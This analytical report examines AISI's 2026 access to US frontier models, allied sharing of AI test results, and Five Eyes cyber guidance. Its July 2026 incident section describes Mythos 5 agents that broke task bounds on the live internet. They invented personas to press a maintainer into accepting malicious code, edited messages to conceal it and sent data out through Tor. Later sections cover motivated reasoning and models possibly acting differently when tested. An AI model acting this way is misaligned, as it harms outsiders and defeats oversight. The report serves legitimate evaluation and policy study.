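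A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. Stan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment and the White House did not reply. Neither the American nor the British official was named. Since they work for different governments, the request is fairly certain, but the stated reason for it comes only from the American official.

Nobody has said when ONCD made the request. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that a White House order prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Politico more cautiously reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far. If ONCD made its request in August, Anthropic was probably complying with it when it left AISI out. If the request came after 1 September, Anthropic had already decided to leave AISI out, perhaps after talking to other US officials.

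It is also unclear how many models AISI did not get early access to. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) links the request to these launches and reports a second model that Anthropic did not submit. Other accounts mention only "new models", and neither company has confirmed that it withheld these three.

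### The reversal in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The change covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Butcher's summary.

Narayan confirmed on the record the next day that Britain would keep its early access and said it had worked closely with the United States to do so. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he was "very confident" AISI could test the latest models. When Bloomberg pressed him on whether the deal would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

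The American side again gave no immediate comment when Reuters put questions to Trump's representatives and the two companies, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A named British minister has vouched for the reversal, but no named American official has publicly confirmed the request or its withdrawal.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which had been out for 40 days when the Telegraph published its story. It is unclear whether AISI ever received that model.

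The reversal allows American companies to share models with AISI but does not require them to, and neither government has published any terms. American officials may still be reviewing each model first, and the reversal may only have shortened AISI's wait.

As far as published accounts show, Narayan did not seek a legal right to access models. The Telegraph expected him to announce amendments requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report security breaches involving AI. He also set up a task force to protect government computers after two pilot projects using frontier AI found more than 1,000 possible weak spots. Britain was therefore increasing its use of these models while its minister warned about depending on them.

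A British law on testing would probably have the same gaps as the EU's AI Act. It might secure tests of products such as Fable, but not of a model that a company keeps out of Britain, and American export law could still block access.

### What AISI has tested since

AISI did get to test the next Mythos model, Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a guide to the model's system card, shows that the card has a section on AISI's testing. The guide came out two days after the model, so AISI almost certainly began testing before the release.

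That section is in the card's chapter on alignment, which means whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The card covers hacking abilities, which Britain's NCSC would most want to know about, in a different chapter. AISI may have tested those too, but the section's place in the card does not show that it did.

There is no public confirmation of whether AISI had early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4. Early access to both is plausible, because AISI tested the original GPT-6 Astra and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, but neither fact shows that it had the models before their release.

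### Why did AISI lose access?

The official American explanation fits much of what the administration did in 2026. An official had already given the same reason for the June export order, and that month's executive order also put partners second. A model that finds flaws in American software is more dangerous to the United States before those flaws are fixed than after.

The claim that this was the policy for every new frontier model is harder to believe. AISI had early access to Mythos Preview, tested Fable 5's safeguards before that model's launch in June, and tested GPT-6 Astra in the week of its release. American officials may have looked at all three models first, which would be consistent with the policy. If they didn't, either the policy was new in September or officials applied it unevenly.

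It is also unclear how AISI's tests would have endangered American systems. An institute testing a model for a few weeks poses a much smaller risk than hundreds of companies using it every day. The United States might still worry that someone would steal the model or the test results from AISI. But according to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that the companies themselves could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. Irving is not neutral about AISI, but if he is right, keeping the institute out would not reduce the bigger risk of theft from the companies.

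Kelly reports that some in Britain feared a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers, and the official's remark about American companies did not ease those fears. Releasing Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations did give them a head start in repairing their software. But AISI sells no models and competes with no American company, so excluding it protected no obvious American business. The White House may have wanted to control who judges American products, though the quick reversal suggests that, if so, it did not care very much about this.

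A third possibility is that Anthropic was reacting to a security incident during AISI's tests of Mythos 5, which AISI reported in July. Anthropic later said it planned to examine the records, and Ticong reports that it paused some outside cyber evaluations after the incident. This could explain why Anthropic left AISI out in early September although OpenAI did not. It does not explain why ONCD made its request to OpenAI as well, and no official or company has publicly given the incident as a reason.

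The two governments also disagree about regulation. Burnham wants common international safety standards, while Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves. This disagreement may have made the White House less inclined to help a British tester, but there is no evidence that it prompted the request.

The best-supported explanation for ONCD's request is the wish to put American security first, though this explanation comes from one unnamed official and does not fit every earlier case. The reason for Anthropic's decision on 1 September is less certain. Official pressure is the most likely cause, because the company said it was coordinating with the US government on access for foreign partners, but the July incident may have contributed.

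### What a delay costs

Anthropic has released a new Mythos model every two to three months. It announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the next three models followed at intervals of 63, 84 and 69 days. If AISI gets a model a month late, it misses a large part of the time that model is the newest.

AISI's own estimates provide a second way to measure the loss. In November 2025 it estimated that the cyber abilities of AI models were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, about 143 days, according to The Decoder. At that pace, abilities grow by a factor of 2^(*d*/143) over a delay of *d* days. The table compares four delays with the 69 days between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2.

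| Delay | Days | Share of the 69 days | Growth in cyber abilities meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the report of the request to the report of the reversal | 17 | 25% | 9% |
| The longest US review under the June executive order | 30 | 43% | 16% |
| From the release of Mythos 5.1 to the report of the reversal | 40 | 58% | 21% |
| From Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2 | 69 | 100% | 40% |

The last column is only a rough guide, since abilities rise in jumps, when a company finishes a new model. It may also be too low, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both "substantially exceeded" the faster trend, though AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

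How much a delay matters depends on what the test is for. One purpose is to warn British defenders about what attackers will soon be able to do. Criminals who cannot get Mythos can eventually download an open model with similar abilities, and the AI Security Institute found that recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. A 30-day delay after release would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that warning time. The NCSC could tolerate that occasionally, although the gap is shrinking and was six to ten months through most of 2025.

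The other purpose is to find weaknesses early enough for the company to fix them before launch, and even a short delay can seriously undermine this. Suppose a company has a model ready for testers five weeks before its planned release. If American officials take the full 30 days and AISI has to wait for them, AISI has five days left. It could run some of its standard tests in that time, but the company would have almost no time to repair a safeguard and let AISI try to break it again. If AISI and the American officials started on the same day, both would have the model for the full five weeks.

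## How allies share the results of model tests

Canada, Australia and New Zealand have no known early access to Mythos models, so in a new model's first weeks their cyber agencies depend on what the developer, AISI or CAISI tells them. The two institutes have worked together since 2024, and a wider network connects them with eight other members. As far as is publicly known, these bodies mostly exchange advice on how to test a model. Governments say much less about whether they also exchange raw results.

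### Agreements between institutes

In April 2024 the British and American AI Safety Institutes, as both were then called, agreed to test models together and to share research, staff and access to models, according to AISI. Access was the hardest to promise because neither institute owns the models it tests.

That year they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. With the help of biology software, Claude matched and sometimes beat human experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences, according to the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. The testers also got past its safeguards in most cases, using jailbreaks that anyone could find online. The business magazine Raconteur reported similar cyber risks in both models. By the time of Raconteur's article, AISI had tested 22 models but had published detailed evaluations of only these two models, both now obsolete.

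AISI and CAISI later worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and fix weaknesses in the companies' safeguards. AISI said both companies gave them non-public tools and details of how the safeguards worked. CAISI has also completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Neither government has said how many of those results AISI has seen.

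In May 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute announced a newer agreement, to share research findings with its Australian counterpart. The memorandum covers insights into what models can do, including in cyberattacks, and allows staff exchanges, according to ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks*. The exchanges could prove more useful than the documents, because visiting staff can learn why earlier attempts at a test failed, which reports rarely explain.

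### A network with ten members

The wider group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The AI Security Institute lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, so New Zealand is the only Five Eyes country outside it.

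The network has run three joint testing exercises. In the November 2024 pilot, members tested one model on two software platforms, debugged the code together and compared how their choices had affected the results. They published findings about the process "rather than the output of the testing itself", according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI.

In February 2025, Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

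The July 2025 exercise was closer to what a cyber agency needs because it tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks on their own. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The AI Security Institute does not name the United States as a participant in this exercise, nor does the Australian account of the language tests. That is a serious gap in a network for comparing tests of mostly American models.

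| Channel | What governments are known to share | What they have not made public |
|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI | Research findings and joint work on particular models and safeguards | Whether they exchange full transcripts or classified findings |
| AISI and Australia's institute | Research findings, testing methods and possibly staff | Any results on a restricted model |
| The international network | Test code, methods and lessons from joint exercises | Any exchange of results on unreleased models |
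| Published reports | Scores, trends and edited excerpts | Most test questions and full transcripts |

Published reports reach every ally at once, including New Zealand. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combined two years of test results but presented them as trends. Trends help a minister decide how much to spend on defence, but a network engineer needs the test transcripts to learn which weaknesses a new model exploits best.

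### How AISI tested Mythos Preview

AISI's cyber tests put a model in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separated from the institute's other systems. The testers give the model a goal and switch off the developer's cyber filters. The model chooses a command, reads the result and chooses another, until it reaches the goal or uses up its token allowance.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview with "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Retrieving the data proves that the break-in worked, so the testers don't need a judge. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI averaged five runs per model and allowed up to 50 million tokens in each.

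These tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to move from machine to machine. AISI therefore also used a cyber range, a simulated network that a model attacks from start to finish. The range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reported that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

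In May AISI tested a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Anthropic supplied this version to its partners, according to The Decoder. An ally relying on AISI's April figures would therefore have underestimated the model Glasswing members were using, even though its name hadn't changed.

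The AI Security Institute describes the simulated networks in these tests as small and undefended, with the attacker having already gained initial access. In a well-run ministry, security staff would be watching for odd logins and could disconnect a machine halfway through the attack. The scores are a better guide to what would happen at one of the many small hospitals where nobody reads the alerts.

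AISI has since had to build harder ranges. In December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's hardest range so far, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026). Once every leading model passes a test, allies can no longer use it to tell which model is most dangerous.

### Why two scores for one model can differ

Suppose institutes in London and Ottawa both test a model that has a 30% chance of taking over a network in each attempt. The chance of seeing at least one takeover in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.7^*n*.

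| Attempts | Chance of at least one takeover | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 66% | 34% |
| 5 | 83% | 17% |
| 10 | 97% | 3% |

Two allies can test the same model honestly and reach different conclusions because they made different numbers of attempts. If Canadian testers make three attempts, they have about a one in three chance of seeing no takeover and concluding that the model can't carry one out. If British testers make ten, they will almost certainly see at least one.

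Ten attempts is still too few to estimate a success rate precisely. With 3 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The rise from 3 to 6 between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be luck. If both versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear more than a third of the time. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version had improved.

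Institutes also choose how to measure success. On The Last Ones, the first version of Mythos Preview completed 69% of the steps but took over the network in 30% of attempts. A minister who saw one figure in a British briefing and the other in a Canadian one might think the institutes disagreed.

Scores also depend on the token budget. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on the range, and scores were still rising at that limit, so an institute that stopped at 50 million would probably have reported a lower score. At the prices Anthropic set for Glasswing partners, 100 million tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on how many of them the model wrote. Ten attempts would cost up to $125,000, which is a lot for a small institute testing several models, although developers may charge testers less or nothing.

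Test scores also depend on the tools a model has. A model with internet access can look up documentation and download software, while one without it can use only what is on the machine. AISI used to allow open internet access in its cyber ranges but stopped after the July incident, and that change alone could lower its later scores.

When two competent tests disagree, the higher score is usually the better guide to what an attacker could do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success shows the model has at least that much ability. A failure may only show that the testers stopped too early. Relying on the higher score assumes the testers did not give the model help that a real attacker would lack.

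Results from several testers can also correct a company's account of its own model. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence on Mythos Preview, including sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's figures partly support the sceptics. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview but half as many as the newer version.

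### The incident of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's cyber evaluations acted against real people and organisations unconnected with the test. AISI was comparing a new range with an existing one and had run seven models a total of 122 times. In ten runs, an agent went beyond its task on the live internet. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models did not do this in any of their 44 runs.

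In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, apparently to reach its target. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

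AISI had made some of this possible. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Errors in the instructions for some runs also made the task look impossible by legitimate means. But Mythos 5 also went out of bounds in runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within an hour. Before going public, AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, about the incident. They worked together to remove what the agent had left and warn the users the agent had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties and began investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI.

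AISI published its *Incident Report* on 4 August, with a longer technical report, and said it had found no real-world harm. The public summary does not mention any allied government among those AISI told in the intervening week, though AISI may have told some privately. Allied governments would have had good reason to want to know, because people in any country could have installed the malicious code if the maintainer had approved the change.

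AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations while it tightened internet controls and built real-time monitoring of each run, with help from Britain's NCSC. Most testing resumed around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). So allies that relied on British results went without some of the most useful ones for two months.

### AISI's investigation

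On 23 October AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study of why the model had behaved this way. The researchers replayed the incident without internet access.

Long runs exceed the text a model can handle, so the software regularly replaces the earlier record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue, while another AI model made up realistic responses to its commands. Separately, they asked Mythos 5 whether an attack would hurt anyone.

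With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. That answer did not change what it did while working on the task. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 often concluded, on weak evidence, that the maintainer was part of the simulation. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file. All the errors of this kind that the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. This matters to any agency that uses Mythos and monitors it by reading its reasoning, because the reasoning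 may make a harmful action look acceptable.

To see whether the problem was more general, the team built 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each started with a summary of failed attempts, and the team counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
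| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without letting AISI test it first, but AISI evidently had the model by October. The 0.3% figure is one run out of 300.

Some of these percentages are uncertain. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so its true rate may well be higher. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, and it might act differently on a real network. The newer Claude models often suspected that their behaviour was being tested, but Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. The researchers say they can't tell whether a model behaved well because it had improved or because it thought it was being tested.

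### Anthropic's analysis and the value of a second test

Anthropic published its own study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the same day. The two organisations had discussed their findings as they worked, and they agree on the main facts. According to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026), Anthropic also judged the behaviour severe. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested.

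XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether later models did better because their training improved or because they knew they were being tested. This slightly overstates the dispute, since AISI left both explanations open. But an allied agency buying Mythos 5.1 needs to know which is right, because it can give the model more freedom than its predecessor if the training improved, but not if the model merely got better at spotting tests.

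Other figures from Anthropic give some reason for caution. In simulations that Ticong described in September, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. That is a drop of more than half, whereas AISI found that the rate had almost vanished.

The two sets of tests measured different things. Anthropic's figures appear to come from its September study of four other incidents, in which an outside firm's evaluations had mistakenly connected Claude to the open internet. According to Anthropic, the model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and counted only attempts to deliver malicious code. Still, an ally that had seen only AISI's 0.3% might have thought the problem was solved, and Anthropic's 30% shows how much that conclusion depends on the scenario. Both tests put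 Mythos 5.1 well below Mythos 5, so an ally can rely on that ranking much more than on either percentage.

Anthropic and AISI also each knew things that the other could not easily find out. Anthropic knows how it trained Mythos 5. AISI suspects that the training rewarded reasoning that helped the model finish its tasks, but it lacks the information to check. AISI could read the full reasoning of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which competitors do not normally show each other. Within two months of the warning about Anthropic's model, AISI had used this access to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for the same behaviour before its release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked outsiders more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

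AISI's test was not fully independent of Anthropic, though. AISI ran the scenarios with its own version of Petri, a testing tool Anthropic had released, and used Anthropic's Opus 5 both to simulate the outside world and to classify what the models did. If Opus 5 systematically misclassifies some kinds of behaviour, AISI's figures will contain the same errors. A Canadian or Japanese institute could provide a valuable check by running the same 100 scenarios with a different company's model as simulator and judge.

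### What stops governments from sharing more

Company secrets are probably the most common obstacle to sharing test results. Developers give testers a model's weaknesses, its hidden reasoning and details of its safeguards because they trust the testers to keep this information confidential. Outside reviewers may also need the company's permission to publish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing, and they expected different terms in future.

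The July incident shows that organisations can share raw transcripts when they all want to. A few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read the unredacted versions, and a larger group could read versions with sensitive details removed. AISI was also giving METR the transcripts for a separate review. So a British government body shared its most sensitive test records with an American company and an American non-profit, and has not said whether any allied government received them. The same two levels of access would work well for an allied institute.

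Classification also makes test results harder to share. The AI Security Institute (AISI) counts secret knowledge of what hostile hackers do among the advantages of having governments run tests. But if AISI builds a scenario from a secret American report, the results may give away part of the report, and the agency that wrote it would have a say in who sees the results. The international network can't easily handle such findings, because most of its members are outside the Five Eyes. AISI could pass them to the NCSC, which can send them to Canada or New Zealand as intelligence. The public would not hear about this sharing, so the lack of published examples is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. The NSA's own classified tests raise the same difficulty.

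Some results are also dangerous in themselves, because the full record of a successful attack on a realistic network amounts to a set of instructions. If test questions leak on to the internet, a developer may unknowingly train its next model on them, and the model will then score well from memory. AISI's October study leaves out the name of the range and anything that would identify the maintainer, but it describes the method in enough detail for another institute to build something similar. That level of detail seems about right for publication, though an allied cyber agency should be able to get more in private.

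Differences between institutes' methods take much less diplomacy to resolve. The network has worked on common practice since its pilot exercise, and companies are now setting conditions too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, for example, includes practices the company developed for outside evaluators. Institutes need to state which version of the model they tested, how many attempts they made, how many tokens they allowed and which tools and filters were switched on. With those details, Canada's institute could interpret a gap between its score and AISI's without seeing the transcripts. Institutes needn't all run identical tests, which would only repeat one another's mistakes.

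## What the Five Eyes cyber agencies and ministers do together about AI

In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies jointly warned organisations about frontier AI. In August the five countries' home affairs ministers committed to "enabling timely access to frontier models". Neither text gives an allied agency a way to get a model. The agencies also write technical guidance together, which is the easiest part of their AI cooperation for outsiders to follow. They say almost nothing about their secret cooperation, including whether the NSA told its allies what it learned when it tried Mythos on American classified systems.

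### The warning of 22 June

Six officials signed the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a three-page statement for company boards and executives. Stephanie Crowe signed for Australia, Rajiv Gupta for Canada, Catriona Robinson for New Zealand and Richard Horne for Britain. David Imbordino of the NSA and Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA, signed for the United States. All six run organisations or departments that defend networks, and nobody signed for the parts of the NSA or GCHQ that break into networks.

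NDTV's *'The Timeline Is Months'* and NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026) wrongly attributed the statement to the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council. The council's members review the conduct of intelligence agencies and do not defend networks.

The most quoted line of the statement is its forecast: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The agencies do not say exactly what will happen in those months. Just before that line, they predict that frontier models will "exceed current industry expectations" and transform both attack and defence, which is too vague to check later. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took them to mean that the public would have access to hacking abilities like those of Fable 5 within the year, while NTD took them to mean that AI might overwhelm government and business defences within months.

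CyberScoop's version is at least testable, and it has held up fairly well. The outlet put open models six to eight months behind the leading companies, fairly close to AISI's estimate, and CNBC's July report on Kimi K3 was consistent with that. But the agencies did not make that prediction, so its accuracy is weak evidence about their judgement.

The agencies also cited no test, incident or intelligence report as evidence, and CyberScoop noted that their statement does not refer to any secret sources. They could have pointed to AISI's published results from April and May, in which Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network. Their phrase about industry expectations suggests that they knew more than the industry did, and some of them probably did. The NSA had been using Mythos since April, and CISA got full access around 10 June, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access,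 people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Readers can't tell whether the forecast rests on secret tests or on AISI's public scores, and if it rests on the scores, the six signatures add authority but no new information.

The agencies' practical advice consists of five actions. A water company, for example, would disconnect pump controls that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, replace or isolate software that the maker no longer supports, limit who can log in to critical systems, and rehearse its response to a break-in. The agencies concede that these actions "are not new", and CyberScoop observed that the guidance has hardly changed in decades.

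That complaint is fair but not serious, because old advice can still be right. If a model finds a flaw in a program whose maker has gone out of business, nobody will write a fix, and isolating the program helps no matter how capable the attacker's model is. The lack of numbers is a bigger weakness. A board whose organisation now installs urgent updates within 30 days can learn from the advice that it should move faster, but not whether ten days would be fast enough.

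### What the agencies left out

The agencies told defenders to use AI as their adversaries do, but did not say how to get access to it. On the day they published the statement, nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 because of the export order that one of the five governments had issued ten days earlier. The statement does not mention the order, restricted models or any company.

This was probably necessary to agree on a joint text, because two of the six signatories worked for the US government and could hardly have signed a complaint about its policy. Andersen was also in a weak position to promise allies anything. His agency had lost more than a third of its staff, and he had told Congress in April that its resources were "more limited than I would like", Axios reported. DiMolfetta found that a week after CISA got Mythos, the agency still had no clear guidance from the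 White House on the model.

New Zealand said slightly more on its own. *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), a press release from New Zealand's NCSC that accompanied the statement, says that the centre "is accessing frontier AI models" and working with their providers. This is the closest thing to public confirmation that one of the smaller partners had a strong model in June, but it falls well short because the centre did not name the models. They could have included Mythos Preview, but an ordinary subscription to Claude Opus 4.8 would also fit the description. The centre added that it was learning from vendors who had been testing "these models", which suggests that at least some of its knowledge was second-hand.

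### The joint guidance

The Five Eyes cyber agencies write most of their joint publications on AI for engineers. Over three years, the subject of these publications has shifted from protecting AI systems to protecting people from them.

The NSA, Britain's NCSC, CISA and other partners released *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* in November 2023. It advises the people who build, supply and run AI systems on how to keep them secure. Much like earlier guidance on databases, it treats a model as valuable software that somebody may attack.

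In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate, the NSA and others added principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as turbines and water pumps. In these systems, an AI error can cause physical damage even if no attacker is involved. For example, a wrong instruction to a valve can flood a street.

The guidance of 20 October 2026 deals with models that do harm while their makers or testers are examining them. The NSA (2026) calls these events "control incidents", meaning that an AI agent takes significant action in the real world that its user did not intend. An agent may get on to a network it has no permission to use, move sensitive data out, or find a flaw and break into a system. The document sets out ten practices for preparing for such incidents, noticing them, containing them and recovering. (The NSA now writes "super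 intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence", and its release gives CAISI what appears to be a new name to match.)

The NSA's announcement names only American bodies "and others", so it does not show whether AISI or any allied agency contributed to the guidance. AISI would have been an obvious source of advice, because it had dealt with an incident of this kind in July.

American agencies sometimes issue advisories without their Five Eyes partners, as the NSA, the FBI and CISA did on 8 September when they accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. This made sense because the victims were American companies. But Australian and Canadian agencies would be well placed to notice if a company tried to hide such a campaign by opening accounts in Sydney or Toronto.

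This guidance shows that the agencies can agree on technical advice and publish it under several governments' names. Advice is much easier to share than a model, because an agency can release advice without a company's permission.

### What the NSA found with Mythos

On 11 June Senator Mark Warner told a Senate banking committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was arguing for compulsory testing of models before release. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

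After the Economist quoted Warner, people on social media turned his words into a false story that an AI had hacked the NSA. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, Warner was referring to an internal exercise in which the NSA's red teams attacked its own networks to find weak points. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said it would be a mistake to take the quotation literally and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions".

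Two unnamed officials gave more modest accounts than Warner's. According to DiMolfetta, one told the Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood Rudd. The other told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The AP story, published by KIRO 7 as *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, adds that Anthropic had worked with US intelligence agencies on the tests. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

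The two versions differ greatly in practice. Suppose Mythos reads the code of a program that guards a secret database and reports after two hours that a badly formed request will crash it. The red team has found a vulnerability within hours, but to break in it still needs a working exploit and a way to reach a machine that isn't connected to the internet. In a short conversation between a general and a senator, "found a way into" could easily become "broke into".

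The Associated Press version is more believable because it is specific about what Mythos did and did not do, but it isn't certain. Officials had reason to play the results down, because flaws in secret networks are embarrassing to admit, and also to play them up, because the administration was defending an export order based on the danger of these models. Even the modest version should worry an allied government, because if Mythos can find flaws within hours in networks that the NSA protects, it can presumably do the same in Ottawa.

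The red teams probably used mostly Mythos Preview, because Mythos 5 had been out for only two days when Warner spoke. The NSA may also have used the model to attack networks as well as defend them. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relayed a report that the agency was using it against foreign networks and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency.

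The export order then disrupted the work. Some NSA analysts were told they would lose Mythos, according to DiMolfetta's sources. The official who spoke to the Economist's editor said the red teams no longer had the model because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing, the same programme under which a bank had used it.

It is unclear how much access the NSA lost. One of DiMolfetta's sources thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements. That would be consistent with the order, which did not cover Mythos Preview. CISA, a much less favoured agency, reportedly still had Mythos Preview five days after the order. The official may have meant only Mythos 5, or the NSA's lawyers may have been cautious.

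By late August, the NSA had a central role in the US government's voluntary testing of new AI models, and its deputy director said it wanted access to "all" of them, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### Did the allies receive the findings?

None of the accounts of these tests mentions an allied government receiving the results. The NSA would have had good reason to withhold much of them, because a report on the weak points of American classified networks would show how to break into them. Like any other sensitive report, it would start out marked NOFORN. If a copy leaked from an ally, the United States would have to fix every weakness in it at once.

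The case for sharing is stronger when the flaw is in a commercial product that all five governments use. The NSA could describe the flaw without identifying the network where its red team found it, just as its analysts cut the paragraph that would reveal a source. The British and Canadians could then protect themselves without learning anything about American systems.

Rudd seems to favour sharing in general. At his first meeting with all his staff, in March, he told them to work with partner countries "until it hurts", according to Defense One's *New NSA director urges more intelligence sharing with allies* (2026). But he said this before Anthropic announced Mythos, and he was not talking about AI tests.

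The NSA probably told its partners something about the tests. Imbordino signed the June statement eleven days after Warner's remark, and his five co-signatories had presumably at least read about the tests in the press and asked him. But this is a guess based on how the agencies usually work. The statement calls their partnership "deep and transparent", but the agencies have not told the public what, if anything, the NSA shared about the tests.

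### The ministers' meeting in Sydney

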